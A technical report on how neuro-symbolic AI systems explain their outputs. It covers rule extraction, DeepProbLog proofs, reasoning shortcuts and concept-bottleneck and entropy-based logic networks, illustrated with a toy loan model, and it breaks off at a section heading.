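# Neuro-symbolic interpretability: how methods that join neural networks and symbols explain themselves, and why they differ

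## What neuro-symbolic systems are and how their explanations can differ

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with an explicit symbolic structure, such as a set of rules, a logic program or a graph. Researchers build such systems to learn from fewer examples, to keep a network within known constraints, and very often to improve interpretability, which is how far a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. Many authors call this "explainability", and this report uses the two words interchangeably.

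### Networks and symbols

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum z through a simple function, often max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples.

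Suppose a bank has trained a very small network on its past loan decisions. The inputs for each applicant are income and debt, both in thousands, and a number D, which is 1 for addresses in the Riverside district and 0 for all others. After training, the network computes

h = max(0, debt − 10)

score = 10 · D − h + 0 · income

and the output is approval whenever the score is above zero. A Riverside applicant with a debt of 15 gets h = 5 and a score of 5, hence approval. With a debt of 25, h is 15 and the score is −5, hence refusal. Applicants from elsewhere can never score above zero. The network therefore approves exactly those Riverside applicants who owe less than 20 thousand, and income plays no part at all.

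Anyone can work this out because the network has only a handful of weights. A network that recognises images has millions, and nearly all of them contribute to every output. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, attributes the difficulty to knowledge spread over many parameters, many layers of non-linear steps, and the tendency of large networks to rely on correlations that predict well but have little meaning. From here on, the example assumes that the bank's staff cannot read their network either.

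A symbolic structure consists of discrete elements with stated meanings, combined by stated rules. One example is "IF district = Riverside AND debt < 20 THEN approve". A person who knows the words can check it, object to it, or change the 20 to a 25. But purely symbolic systems cannot learn from raw inputs such as photographs or scanned pay slips, and somebody has to supply them with facts. Researchers combined neural networks with symbols because they hoped to use the network to process raw data and to express the reasoning in symbols that people can follow.

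But symbolic form does not by itself make a structure readable, as Stan and colleagues point out. Much depends on how large the structure is, which logical notation it uses and whether its terms mean anything to the reader. A loan officer could do nothing with a list of two thousand rules with conditions like "unit 417 above 0.3", even though the list is symbolic.

### A short history

The idea of reading a network as logic is as old as the artificial neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) observed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, so its firing at a given moment can stand for a proposition that is true or false. Their model neuron fires if enough excitatory inputs and no inhibitory inputs were active one step earlier. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be active, and "or" if it needs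 only one. An inhibitory input adds "and not". They proved that every net without loops can be described by a logical formula of this kind, and that a net can be built for every such formula. They illustrated this with a known illusion, in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment and cold if it stays. They wrote the two conditions as formulas and derived a wiring diagram from them.

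They also showed that a fictitious net with fixed connections could reproduce the behaviour of real nervous tissue, which changes as it learns. They denied that this equivalence was a factual explanation of what the tissue does. Two systems can behave the same way through different mechanisms, and much of the later argument about extracted rules concerns this difference between matching behaviour and matching mechanism.

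Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, date the dominance of symbolic methods from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. The best-known systems late in that period were expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections, is the standard example of one that could explain itself. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues (revised from a 1977 paper), reproduces one of its rules: if the organism's Gram stain is negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. The paper also reproduces a consultation in which a question appeared on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. MYCIN displayed the rule it was using, with the conditions already established (Gram-negative, rod-shaped,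 able to grow with or without oxygen) listed separately from the one still open, and gave the rule's goal, which was to determine the organism's category. A second WHY moved up one goal, to determining the organism's identity. HOW traced an established fact back to the rule that had established it or, for the Gram stain, to the physician's answer to question 11.

MYCIN could do all this because it stored a tree of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, and its explanations were printouts of that record. According to the project's own retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the facility began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team then realised that an English version would help physicians. The retrospective also acknowledges that MYCIN's rules did not contain the medical reasons why a conclusion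 follows from its premises, so even from an exact record of the computation, a student who did not already know the rule learned only that the program had applied it.

In the 1990s researchers returned to neural networks and tried to extract rules from them. KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik described in 1994, built a network from if-then rules, trained it on examples, and extracted revised rules from the trained network. Such work remained niche. In the early 2010s deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, overtook other methods in image recognition and elsewhere, and understanding what these networks were doing became pressing. The first widely used explanation methods scored pixels or other input features by how much they mattered for an output. Stan and colleagues argue that explanations at this level often fail the people who need them, since a doctor wants an explanation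 in terms of conditions and risk factors. They also find that work on symbolic explanation of deep networks accelerated after 2020.

### Four dimensions, on one loan model

The explanations that came out of this work differ along four dimensions, and the bank's model is enough to show all of them.

Scope is how much an explanation covers. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example that the bank refused this Riverside applicant because of a debt of 25 thousand. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example that it approves applicants with Riverside addresses and debts under 20 thousand and refuses everyone else. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language-processing networks, adds an intermediate kind that covers one output class. For the bank, this would be a list of everything that leads to a refusal.

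Stage concerns where the explanation comes from. A built-in explanation (also called "ante-hoc" or "intrinsic") is part of the computation that makes the prediction. A post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. The bank's network has no built-in explanation. Suppose the bank rebuilds its system so that a network reads the applicant's scanned documents and outputs only two facts, "low debt" (under 20 thousand) and "steady income". A written rule then approves applicants for whom both are true. The two facts are concepts, which are human-named properties that a network predicts or represents. If the rebuilt system refuses someone because "low debt" came out false, that reason is a built-in explanation because it is a step in the computation.

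A method is model-agnostic if it works for any model that one can query, and model-specific if it depends on the internals of one kind of model. To test whether debt matters, an analyst could submit the same application with different debts and see whether the decision changes. This would work equally well on a network, a decision tree or a human clerk. The analyst could also see that the network's weight on income is zero and conclude that income is irrelevant. This requires access to the weights and knowledge of how the architecture uses them. Both methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied after the fact. Madsen and colleagues stress that post-hoc methods need not be model-agnostic, and many in their survey require gradients or the full set of weights.

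Finally, explanations can differ in form, meaning the kind of object the person receives. Besides a rule, an explanation can be a proof that lists the steps from the applicant's data to the decision, or a short program that someone can run again. It can also be a path in a graph (applicant, lives on Mill Lane, lies in Riverside), a named concept with its value, or a contrast, such as "with a debt of 18 instead of 25, the answer would have been yes."

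These are four separate questions, and a reader cannot answer them from the text of an explanation alone. In the rebuilt system, the rule "IF debt is 20 or more THEN refuse" is built-in and global because it follows directly from the rule that the system executes. For the original network, the same rule would be an after-the-fact explanation. It would be model-specific if an analyst derived it from the weights, and model-agnostic if the analyst guessed it from a few thousand queries. The rule serves as a local explanation when it is quoted in a letter to one applicant. These cases deserve very different degrees of trust, even though the wording is the same.

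Built-in explanations tend to be model-specific because they are part of the model's computation, so somebody has to design the model around them. A method that only queries a model does not use its internals. Michel–Delétie and Sarker found that every built-in method they classified was model-specific except one. The exception, by Seungeon Lee and co-authors, changes the last layer and the training of a deep model so that it produces its own explanations. It is model-agnostic only in a looser sense, since it may suit many networks but has to alter each of them. Scope and stage can combine more freely, and the same review saw no clear correlation between them.

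### Faithfulness, fidelity and soundness

Three standards for judging an explanation have similar names but measure different things. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an extracted symbolic model gives the same output as the network it explains. An extracted rule is sound if, on any data, the network also predicts everything the rule derives.

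Suppose the bank hires an analyst who cannot see the network's weights. The analyst collects the network's decisions on 100 past applicants and fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people can read instead. The surrogate is the rule "approve if income is at least 40 and debt is under 20, otherwise refuse". The applicants fall into five groups.

| Applicants | Number | Network | Surrogate |
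|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 20 or more | 40 | refuse | refuse |
| Debt under 20, Riverside, income 40 or more | 28 | approve | approve |
| Debt under 20, Riverside, income under 40 | 2 | approve | refuse |
| Debt under 20, elsewhere, income under 40 | 27 | refuse | refuse |
| Debt under 20, elsewhere, income 40 or more | 3 | refuse | approve |

The two agree on 40 + 28 + 27 = 95 applicants, so fidelity is 95 per cent. But the surrogate is wrong about what the bank most needs to know. It cites income, which the network ignores, and omits district, which decides every low-debt case. It usually agrees with the network because Riverside residents in this sample happen to earn more. An applicant from another district who believed the surrogate might raise her income from 30 to 60 thousand, reapply, and be refused again. Fidelity also depends on the sample. In a town where income and district are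 unrelated and each divides the population in half, the surrogate would agree with the network on only half of the low-debt applicants.

The surrogate is not sound either, since the network refuses 3 of the 31 people the surrogate approves. By contrast, the rule "IF Riverside AND debt < 15 THEN approve" is sound, because the network approves everyone who meets these conditions, in this sample or any other. The rule is incomplete, because it does not cover Riverside applicants who owe between 15 and 20 thousand. If the sample of 100 includes 6 such applicants, and we count everyone the rule does not cover as refused, its fidelity is 94 per cent, slightly below that of the misleading surrogate. Stan and colleagues cite a 2001 work by d'Avila Garcez and colleagues for the view that extraction from a large network may never be complete but should aim to be sound.

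A sound rule is not necessarily faithful, because soundness only guarantees something about the network's outputs, even when it holds for all possible data. If we add "AND income at least 40" to the sound rule, it remains sound, because it now covers fewer people, all of whom the network still approves. But the rule again mentions income, which the network does not use.

Of the three, faithfulness is the hardest to measure, and researchers often don't measure it. Michel–Delétie and Sarker report that the papers they reviewed seldom assessed how well explanations matched the actual decision process, so readers had to study each method in depth to judge. They also mention the risk of "fair-washing", in which a respectable reason hides a biased decision. This could happen unintentionally, for example if a surrogate uses income where the network uses postcode. Built-in explanations need checking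 too, and Madsen and colleagues endorse Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified. Their example is attention, a component of language models that shows how strongly the model weighs each word. Studies of whether those weights explain the model's outputs have reached contradictory conclusions.

### Where the symbols enter

Symbols can enter a system after training, during training, or when it makes a prediction. Stan and colleagues organise their review by these three categories, and the last contains the most designs.

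Extraction happens after training. In their definition, an extraction procedure leaves the network unchanged and returns a symbolic object, such as a rule set or a decision tree, whose predictions approximate the network's on some population of inputs. The analyst's surrogate is one example. Extraction cannot reduce the network's accuracy, but the size of the result is often a problem. A compact rule set misses unusual cases, and one that covers them all may be too long to read.

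Injection happens during training. Its usual form adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = L(θ) + λ · L_sym(θ; C)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the ordinary task loss, C is a set of rules, L_sym measures how badly the outputs break those rules, and λ sets how much the rules count. Suppose the bank trains a network to output a probability p of approval, under the rule "refuse anyone with a debt above 50". For an applicant with a debt of 60, the penalty can be p. If the records show that a clerk once approved such a person, the task loss for this example is −ln p, which pulls p towards 1, and the total is −ln p + λp. With λ = 0.5 the total is lowest at p = 1, so the best output still matches the clerk's decision. With λ = 5 it is lowest at p = 1/5. No finite λ brings the best p down to zero, which is why Stan and colleagues separate soft penalties from constraints built into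 the architecture. Only the built-in constraints can guarantee that the network obeys the rules.

The more serious problem for interpretability is that injection may change what a network does without leaving anything to read, because the penalty is used only during training. The bank deploys a set of weights that is no easier to read than before. Staff can check whether a given output respects the rule about debts above 50, but the rule doesn't explain why the network refused an applicant who owes 15. Stan and colleagues make the same observation about networks that learn from rule-generated examples or labels. These networks are not guaranteed to provide an explanation at prediction time unless the training material included reasons or somebody extracts rules afterwards.

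Hybrid designs run a symbolic reasoning step as part of the prediction. If g is the network and R the reasoning step, the output is R(g(x)), and the trace of R serves as a built-in explanation. The bank's rebuilt system is the simplest version, a pipeline in which a network supplies facts to a rule. Other hybrids turn the rules into layers that training can adjust, or let a network call an outside solver when needed. Designers can also combine hybrid designs with injection and extraction, as in KBANN, which inserted rules into a network and then extracted revised versions of them.

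A hybrid's trace covers only the symbolic part. When the rebuilt system refuses an applicant because "steady income" is false, the rule explains how that fact led to the refusal, but the network's step from the scanned pay slip to the fact is as opaque as in any other network. If most of the steadily employed applicants in the training data work for one large firm, the network may set "steady income" to true whenever it detects that firm's letterhead. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gives right answers and obeys its rules while its symbols have unintended meanings. The explanation then correctly describes how the rule was applied but still misinforms the reader.

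### Eight cases that span the differences

The rest of this report examines eight cases, chosen for their spread across these dimensions rather than their popularity. DeepProbLog and the pipelines that connect a language model to a solver both execute symbols during prediction, and their explanations are proofs or programs for single answers. Entropy-based logic networks also have built-in explanations, but these are rules over named concepts. Monotonic graph networks restrict the weights so that extracted rules provably match the model, which makes soundness possible. Interchange intervention training injects a causal model during training, and Michel–Delétie and Sarker list both its stage and its model dependence as ambiguous. NeSyFOLD and concept induction, which form a single case, look for rules and names inside an image classifier. Formal explanations start from an existing hybrid system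 and compute a smallest set of facts that determines a given answer. The method in the last case treats an agent as a black box and answers a user's "why not do this instead?" with a contrast in the user's own vocabulary.

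## DeepProbLog: adding handwritten digits with a readable proof

DeepProbLog is a programming language in which a neural network supplies probabilities and a logic program reasons with them. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) built it on ProbLog, an older language for logic programs with uncertain facts. One of their demonstrations was adding two handwritten digits, which later researchers adopted as a standard test. Anyone can check a sum, so the task makes it easy to see what a built-in explanation does and doesn't cover.

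A ProbLog program consists of facts with probabilities and rules that connect them. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it, and she hears it with probability 0.5. ProbLog finds the probability of a call by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts in which Mary calls, which comes to 0.14. DeepProbLog differs only in that the probability of a fact may come from a neural network, for example the probability that a certain image shows a 3.

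### From two images to a proof

The addition program has two lines. The first declares a network that takes an image and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The second defines Z as the sum of images X and Y if X shows a digit N1, Y shows a digit N2, and Z equals N1 + N2. The images come from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits.

Say the network's output for image A is 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "2", and for image B it is 0.7 for "2" and 0.3 for "1". How probable is it that the sum is 3? DeepProbLog works backwards from this question and collects every way of deriving it. Four pairs of digits add up to 3, but 0 + 3 and 3 + 0 have probability zero here, so two proofs matter:

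P(sum = 3) = P(A is 1) · P(B is 2) + P(A is 2) · P(B is 1) = 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

The same calculation gives 0.24 for a sum of 2 and 0.14 for a sum of 4, so the system answers 3. Its explanation is the proof "A is a 1, B is a 2, and 1 + 2 = 3", which accounts for 0.56 of the 0.62 probability of that answer, or 90 per cent. Like MYCIN's replies to WHY and HOW, the proof records the derivation, but here each step also has a weight.

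DeepProbLog turns the collected proofs into a logical formula, which it compiles into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Compilation is the slow part. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, an extended version of the paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) report that finding and compiling the proofs took an average of 0.01 seconds per example for digit addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game. They store and reuse the circuits because only the probabilities change between examples of the same shape.

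A single proof does not always represent the answer this well. Take two blurred images, each with probability 0.4 of being a 0, 0.3 of being a 1 and 0.3 of being a 2. The most probable sum is 2, with a total probability of 0.33 from three proofs: 0 + 2 and 2 + 0 with 0.12 each, and 1 + 1 with 0.09. Each of these is less probable than 0 + 0, which has probability 0.16 but gives a different sum. A reader who saw only one of these three proofs would have a poor understanding of why the system chose 2. The complete explanation is the whole list of proofs, which can become very long in larger programs.

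### How sums teach digits

Manhaeve and colleagues trained the network on pairs of images labelled only with their sum, not with the individual digits. The loss was −ln P(correct sum). If the correct sum for the pair above is 3, the loss is 0.48, and training has to raise P(sum is 3) above 0.62 to lower it. In the formula, a small increase in P(A is 1) raises this probability by 0.7 times that amount, while the same increase in P(A is 2) raises it by only 0.3 times. DeepProbLog computes these derivatives on the circuit and passes them to the network, where ordinary training uses them to update the weights.

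Another way to see the effect is to ask what the sum reveals about the digits. Before the label, A was a 1 with probability 0.8. Given that the sum is 3, A is a 1 with probability 0.56/0.62, or 0.90. For B being a 2, the figure rises from 0.7 to 0.90. These differences are exactly the push that training gives to the network's scores: up by 0.10 for "A is a 1" and by 0.20 for "B is a 2", and down by the same amounts for the alternatives. (This holds for the usual last layer, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to one.)

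A single example can push the network toward the wrong digits, if A is really a 2 and B a 1, but only the correct digits fit many examples together. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a short argument. Let α(c) be the digit that the network assigns to images of the digit c. The training data includes pairs in which both images show c, and their sum is 2c. To get these right, the network needs α(c) + α(c) = 2c, so α(c) = c for each of the ten digits. The argument requires that the data contain such pairs and that one network classify each image separately.

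With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.20 per cent of the test sums right, against 93.46 per cent for a plain network that classified each pair directly into one of the 19 possible sums. The figures were 92.18 and 78.32 per cent with 3,000 pairs, and 67.19 and 23.64 per cent with 300, although DeepProbLog's result with 300 varied a lot between runs. Manhaeve and colleagues also reused the digit network, without more training, in a program that adds two-digit numbers, where it reached 93.36 per cent. The plain network reached 60.85 per cent after training on 15,000 examples of that task.

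### What the proof covers

DeepProbLog's explanations are built in, because the system computes its answer by evaluating the proofs. They are also model-specific, because someone has to write the program around the network. Each proof is a local explanation, covering a single answer. The program is a global explanation, but as in any hybrid, it covers only the symbolic part, which here is the step from digits to sums.

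Researchers disagree about how interpretable this makes the system. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies into five classes of explainability. They put a related system, which also adds MNIST digits by an explicit rule, in the lowest class with 73 other studies, because the step from image to symbol remains in the network's weights, where nobody can inspect it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from a working group at a workshop of the French national research organisation CNRS. They hold that such systems can typically count as interpretable by design, because a person can trace which symbols led to which prediction and correct a wrong symbol.

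Marra and colleagues attach two conditions, however. The reasoning must not be too complex, and the symbols must mean the same thing in the network and the program. They add that the explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. For that they point to separate methods that analyse the network itself, for example by finding the circuits inside it that carry out a computation. So the two groups of researchers agree about the network and differ mainly on how much weight to give the readable half. Zhang and Sheng's classification seems too harsh for a system whose every wrong sum can be traced to a misread digit. But that tracing is useful only if "A is a 1" means that A shows a 1, and training on final answers does not always ensure this.

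### Reasoning shortcuts

Exclusive-or is the simplest task in which it fails. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose a system sees two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and learns only from the exclusive-or of the pair. Now let the network swap the two meanings, so that it classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Two equal bits are still equal after the swap, and two different bits still differ:

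(1 − a) ⊕ (1 − b) = a ⊕ b

All the answers stay correct. For an image of a 0 followed by an image of a 1, the system outputs 1 and gives the proof "the first is a 1, the second is a 0, and they differ". Both digits in the proof are wrong. More training data of the same kind cannot fix this, because the swapped network already has the lowest possible loss.

This happened in an early DeepProbLog experiment, in which Manhaeve and colleagues (2019) trained two networks on pictures of two coins labelled only "same" or "different". Each network could learn to recognise either coin, and heads and tails could be swapped, so four solutions fitted the labels equally well. Out of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found one of the others. The intended solution therefore made up one in four of the successful runs, as chance would predict. After they added 10 examples that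 also gave heads or tails for one coin, 92 runs found the intended solution. In the poker game, 4 of 10 runs failed, some because the network had swapped queens and aces, others because it had merged two kinds of card.

Marconato and colleagues gave the general account in 2023. Their definition counts as a reasoning shortcut any assignment of concepts, other than the true one, that fits the training labels as well as possible. In the simplest setting, it is possible to count the shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts of an example, β the rule that turns concepts into a label, and α the network's reading of g. A reading achieves the best possible score if

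β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The correct reading, α(g) = g, always passes, and every other α that passes is a shortcut. For two-bit exclusive-or with one network that classifies each image separately, there are four possible readings: the correct one, the swap, "always 0" and "always 1". The last two fail whenever the bits differ, so the swap is the only shortcut.

By this condition, the likelihood of shortcuts depends on the rule, the network's design, the training objective and the range of combinations in the data. With three bits instead of two, swapping 0 and 1 always changes the answer, and only the correct reading still gives the right answers. But if the network takes in all three bits at once, it can turn any combination into any other with the same answer, so 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 readings give the right answers. Marconato and colleagues found the same effect of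 network design in digit addition with the complete data. When the network processed both images together, 29 of 30 well-trained DeepProbLog models had learned a shortcut, compared with none when it classified each image separately.

A wrong reading can cause harm even when the answers are right, as Marconato and colleagues' driving example shows. A car has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Since both lead to the same action, the network can encode pedestrians as red lights and still make no mistake on any training image. Suppose an engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance, with an added rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive at pedestrians during an emergency, because the network reads them as red lights. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a later overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), adds that the explanation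 was already wrong before anyone changed the rules, because the car would give "red light" as its reason for stopping in front of a person. A formal proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true also guarantees little if the network does not set "pedestrian" to true when a pedestrian is there.

### Measuring answers and concepts separately

To find out how often this happens, researchers need test images with known concepts, so they can score the concepts as well as the answers. Marconato and colleagues did this in 2023 on three relevant tasks, using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100.

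The first task is digit addition with most pairs missing. The training data contains the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 for the even digits, and 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9 for the odd ones. No pair mixes the two groups and no digit appears with itself, so the earlier argument that the sums determine the digits no longer applies. For example, a network could read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7. It would get every even digit wrong but all four even sums right (1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 5 + 5 = 10, 5 + 7 = 12).

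The second task has only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The third, BDD-OIA, consists of frames from real driving videos. The system decides among four actions using 21 concepts such as "red light" and "road clear". The table gives DeepProbLog's results with and without several remedies. One remedy, the entropy penalty, discourages the network from using only a few of the available concepts.

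| Task | Training | Answers (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, most pairs missing | sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | + labels for two digits | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| | + entropy penalty | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| | + both | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Three pairs of digits | sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| | products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| | sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
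| | + entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| | + concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| | + both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

On the addition task with missing pairs, the entropy penalty brought the answer score to 98.1 while the concept score stayed at 0.1. Almost every proof named the wrong digits, which the answer score alone would not reveal. Semantic loss, a method that uses the rules as a penalty during training, had the same problem, scoring 99.3 on the answers and 0.2 on the concepts.

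Both digit tasks were designed to invite shortcuts, so these scores do not show how common shortcuts are in practice. The driving data is better evidence of that. However, even a model trained directly on its concept labels scored only 60.3, and the labels for left turns were poor. About 60 therefore seems to be the most this network could learn from this data, so the damage from training on actions alone is the gap between 39.4 and 60, not 100.

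### Remedies and what they achieve

The most direct remedy is labelling some concepts. If people labelled every concept in every example, only the correct reading would fit, but that would also remove the main attraction of learning from answers alone. A few labels sometimes suffice, as with the coins. In the addition task with missing pairs, labels for the digits 4 and 9 should in principle have been enough. Once 4 is fixed, the sum 4 + 6 = 10 fixes 6, then 0 + 6 = 6 fixes 0, and so on through the even digits. Fixing 9 does the same for the odd digits. In the experiment, however, these labels alone left the concept score at 0.1, and the digits came out mostly right only with the entropy penalty as well, so training can miss the correct solution even when no other solution fits. On the driving data, concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the answer score by 3.

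Extra tasks worked best where they were available. With the three pairs of digits, the sums allow a shortcut that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. This shortcut fails on products, since 0 times 2 would become 1 times 1. Products alone leave the 2 undetermined, because it only appears next to a 0. Using both tasks brought the concept score to 99.8. It is hard to find a second task that uses the same concepts and rules out the shortcuts of the first, and a set of driving videos doesn't provide one.

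Penalties that need no labels are weaker. One measures how well a second network can redraw each image from the predicted concepts. This prevents the system from merging two digits into one symbol, but not from swapping two digits, since the second network can learn the swapped code. The entropy penalty mainly helps prevent collapse. In a variant of digit addition, Manhaeve and colleagues trained the system on sets of three images, with only the information that the first two add up to the third. Without a penalty, the network soon classified every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. A strong enough entropy penalty consistently led it to the correct digits.

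Another approach is to make the system show its uncertainty about what the concepts mean, since the data may not settle it. If both readings of the exclusive-or task fit, the model should give each a probability of 0.5, so that a person can see which concepts need labels. BEARS, which Marconato and other researchers introduced in 2024, estimates this kind of uncertainty. This is difficult for the many systems that predict each concept independently of the others. If the answer is 1, the bits are either (0, 1) or (1, 0). Independent predictions of 0.5 for each bit also give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0.25 each, so the probability of the correct answer drops to one half. To get the answer right, the model has to put all its probability on one reading, which may be the wrong one. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), a 2025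 study established that independence prevents models from representing such uncertainty correctly. Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a choice made in particular models. DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can make concepts depend on one another.

Work since 2025 has tried to make the remedies easier to apply. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) ties concepts to prototypes, typical examples that anchor a symbol's meaning, and so needs very few labels. It reports strong results on rsbench, a 2024 set of test tasks that includes procedures for formally checking whether a task allows shortcuts. Its argument that prototypes greatly reduce the number of shortcuts relies on images of the same concept lying close together in the network's internal representation, which is plausible for digits but less certain for a crowded street. In *Differentiable Logic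 Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and conclude that how a system couples its logic to its network is critical for reducing shortcuts.

Marconato and colleagues are more cautious about design in the August 2026 version of their overview. They argue that changing the neuro-symbolic architecture cannot prevent shortcuts by itself. The 2023 results support this, because the models that failed on the addition task with missing pairs already classified each image separately, and that design had eliminated shortcuts when the data was complete. They describe finding effective remedies that don't require much labelling as an open problem. Checking for shortcuts takes less labelling than preventing them, since only a test set needs labelled concepts, and the check is still necessary when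 a model scores well on the answers.

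## Entropy-based logic networks: rules over named concepts

If people label the concepts in the training data, a network can learn to recognise a pedestrian from those labels instead of from final answers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to build such a network. Its first part, g, turns an input x into scores for a fixed list of named concepts. Its second part, f, computes the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The concepts are called a "bottleneck" because all information about the input must pass through them to reach f. The bank's rebuilt loan system has the same structure, but a person wrote its rule, whereas f is learned from data.

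The idea is older than its name, and *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which introduces a recent variant, traces it to attribute-based image classifiers of 2009. Those classifiers needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Models trained to match images with text, chiefly CLIP, have since removed that requirement because they can score how well an image fits a phrase such as "black wings".

### What the bottleneck provides

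Koh and colleagues used two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee x-ray records, which a model has to grade for arthritis on a four-level scale. Radiologists use the dataset's ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to assign the grade. The second has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts, although it receives predicted ones when the system is in use. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

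task loss + λ · concept loss

so that errors in the final label can also change how the network scores the concepts. The table compares the resulting errors with those of an ordinary network that ignores concepts.

| Training | X-ray grade (root-mean-square error) | Bird species (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

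The bottleneck did not increase prediction error on the x-rays, but it increased error on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points, with the smallest increase under joint training. The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts accurately. They got about 3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9 per cent when Koh and colleagues tried to predict the attributes from the ordinary network's hidden layer after training.

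A person can also change a concept's value and see how the prediction changes. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct its value, and f recomputes the grade. This fails if the network predicts concepts alongside the label without using them, and it is unreliable if f also takes the image as input. The new grade shows how the model uses the concept, not how the disease works. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the "swelling" value can therefore improve a prediction even if treating the swelling would do nothing for the disease.

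The way the birds were labelled limits what the accuracy figures mean. Because the attribute labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged, even one whose wings are out of the picture. A network can therefore score well on "black wings" by recognising crows, although it is meant to identify the species from the attributes.

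A bottleneck also doesn't produce a rule. For the birds, f was a weighted sum of 112 concepts for each of 200 species, which takes 22,400 weights. For the x-rays, it was a small three-layer network. The reader knows which concepts go into f but can't follow how f combines them.

### From relevance weights to a rule

*Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) addresses this second half. It describes a network that takes concept scores between 0 and 1 as input, learns to rely on only a few of them for each class, and converts its behaviour on those few into a logical formula. The scores can come from the first part of a concept bottleneck or directly from a table of facts.

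The selection works through a relevance weight for each concept. For a given class, let γ_j be the sum of the absolute values of the weights that lead from concept j into the first layer. The relevance of the concept is

α_j = exp(γ_j / τ) / Σ_l exp(γ_l / τ)

The α values are positive and add up to one, and a smaller τ exaggerates the differences between them. The network divides each α_j by the largest one, so the most relevant concept has a relative weight of 1. It then multiplies each concept score by its relative weight, so a concept with a relative weight near zero hardly affects the answer.

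Ordinary training might still spread the relevance over dozens of concepts, so the loss has an extra term:

total loss = task loss + λ · H(α), where H(α) = −Σ_j α_j ln α_j

H is the entropy of the relevance weights. It is highest when all concepts are equally relevant and falls to zero when one concept has all the relevance. Training therefore keeps an additional concept only if it reduces the task loss by more than the entropy it adds.

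The rule comes from a truth table. To build the table, the procedure keeps the concepts whose relative weight is at least a threshold, such as 0.5, rounds their scores to true or false, and records the class the network chose. To explain one input, it joins the kept concepts with "and", putting "not" before the false ones. To explain a whole class, it joins the different explanations of all inputs in that class with "or" and simplifies the result.

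### A worked example with three concepts

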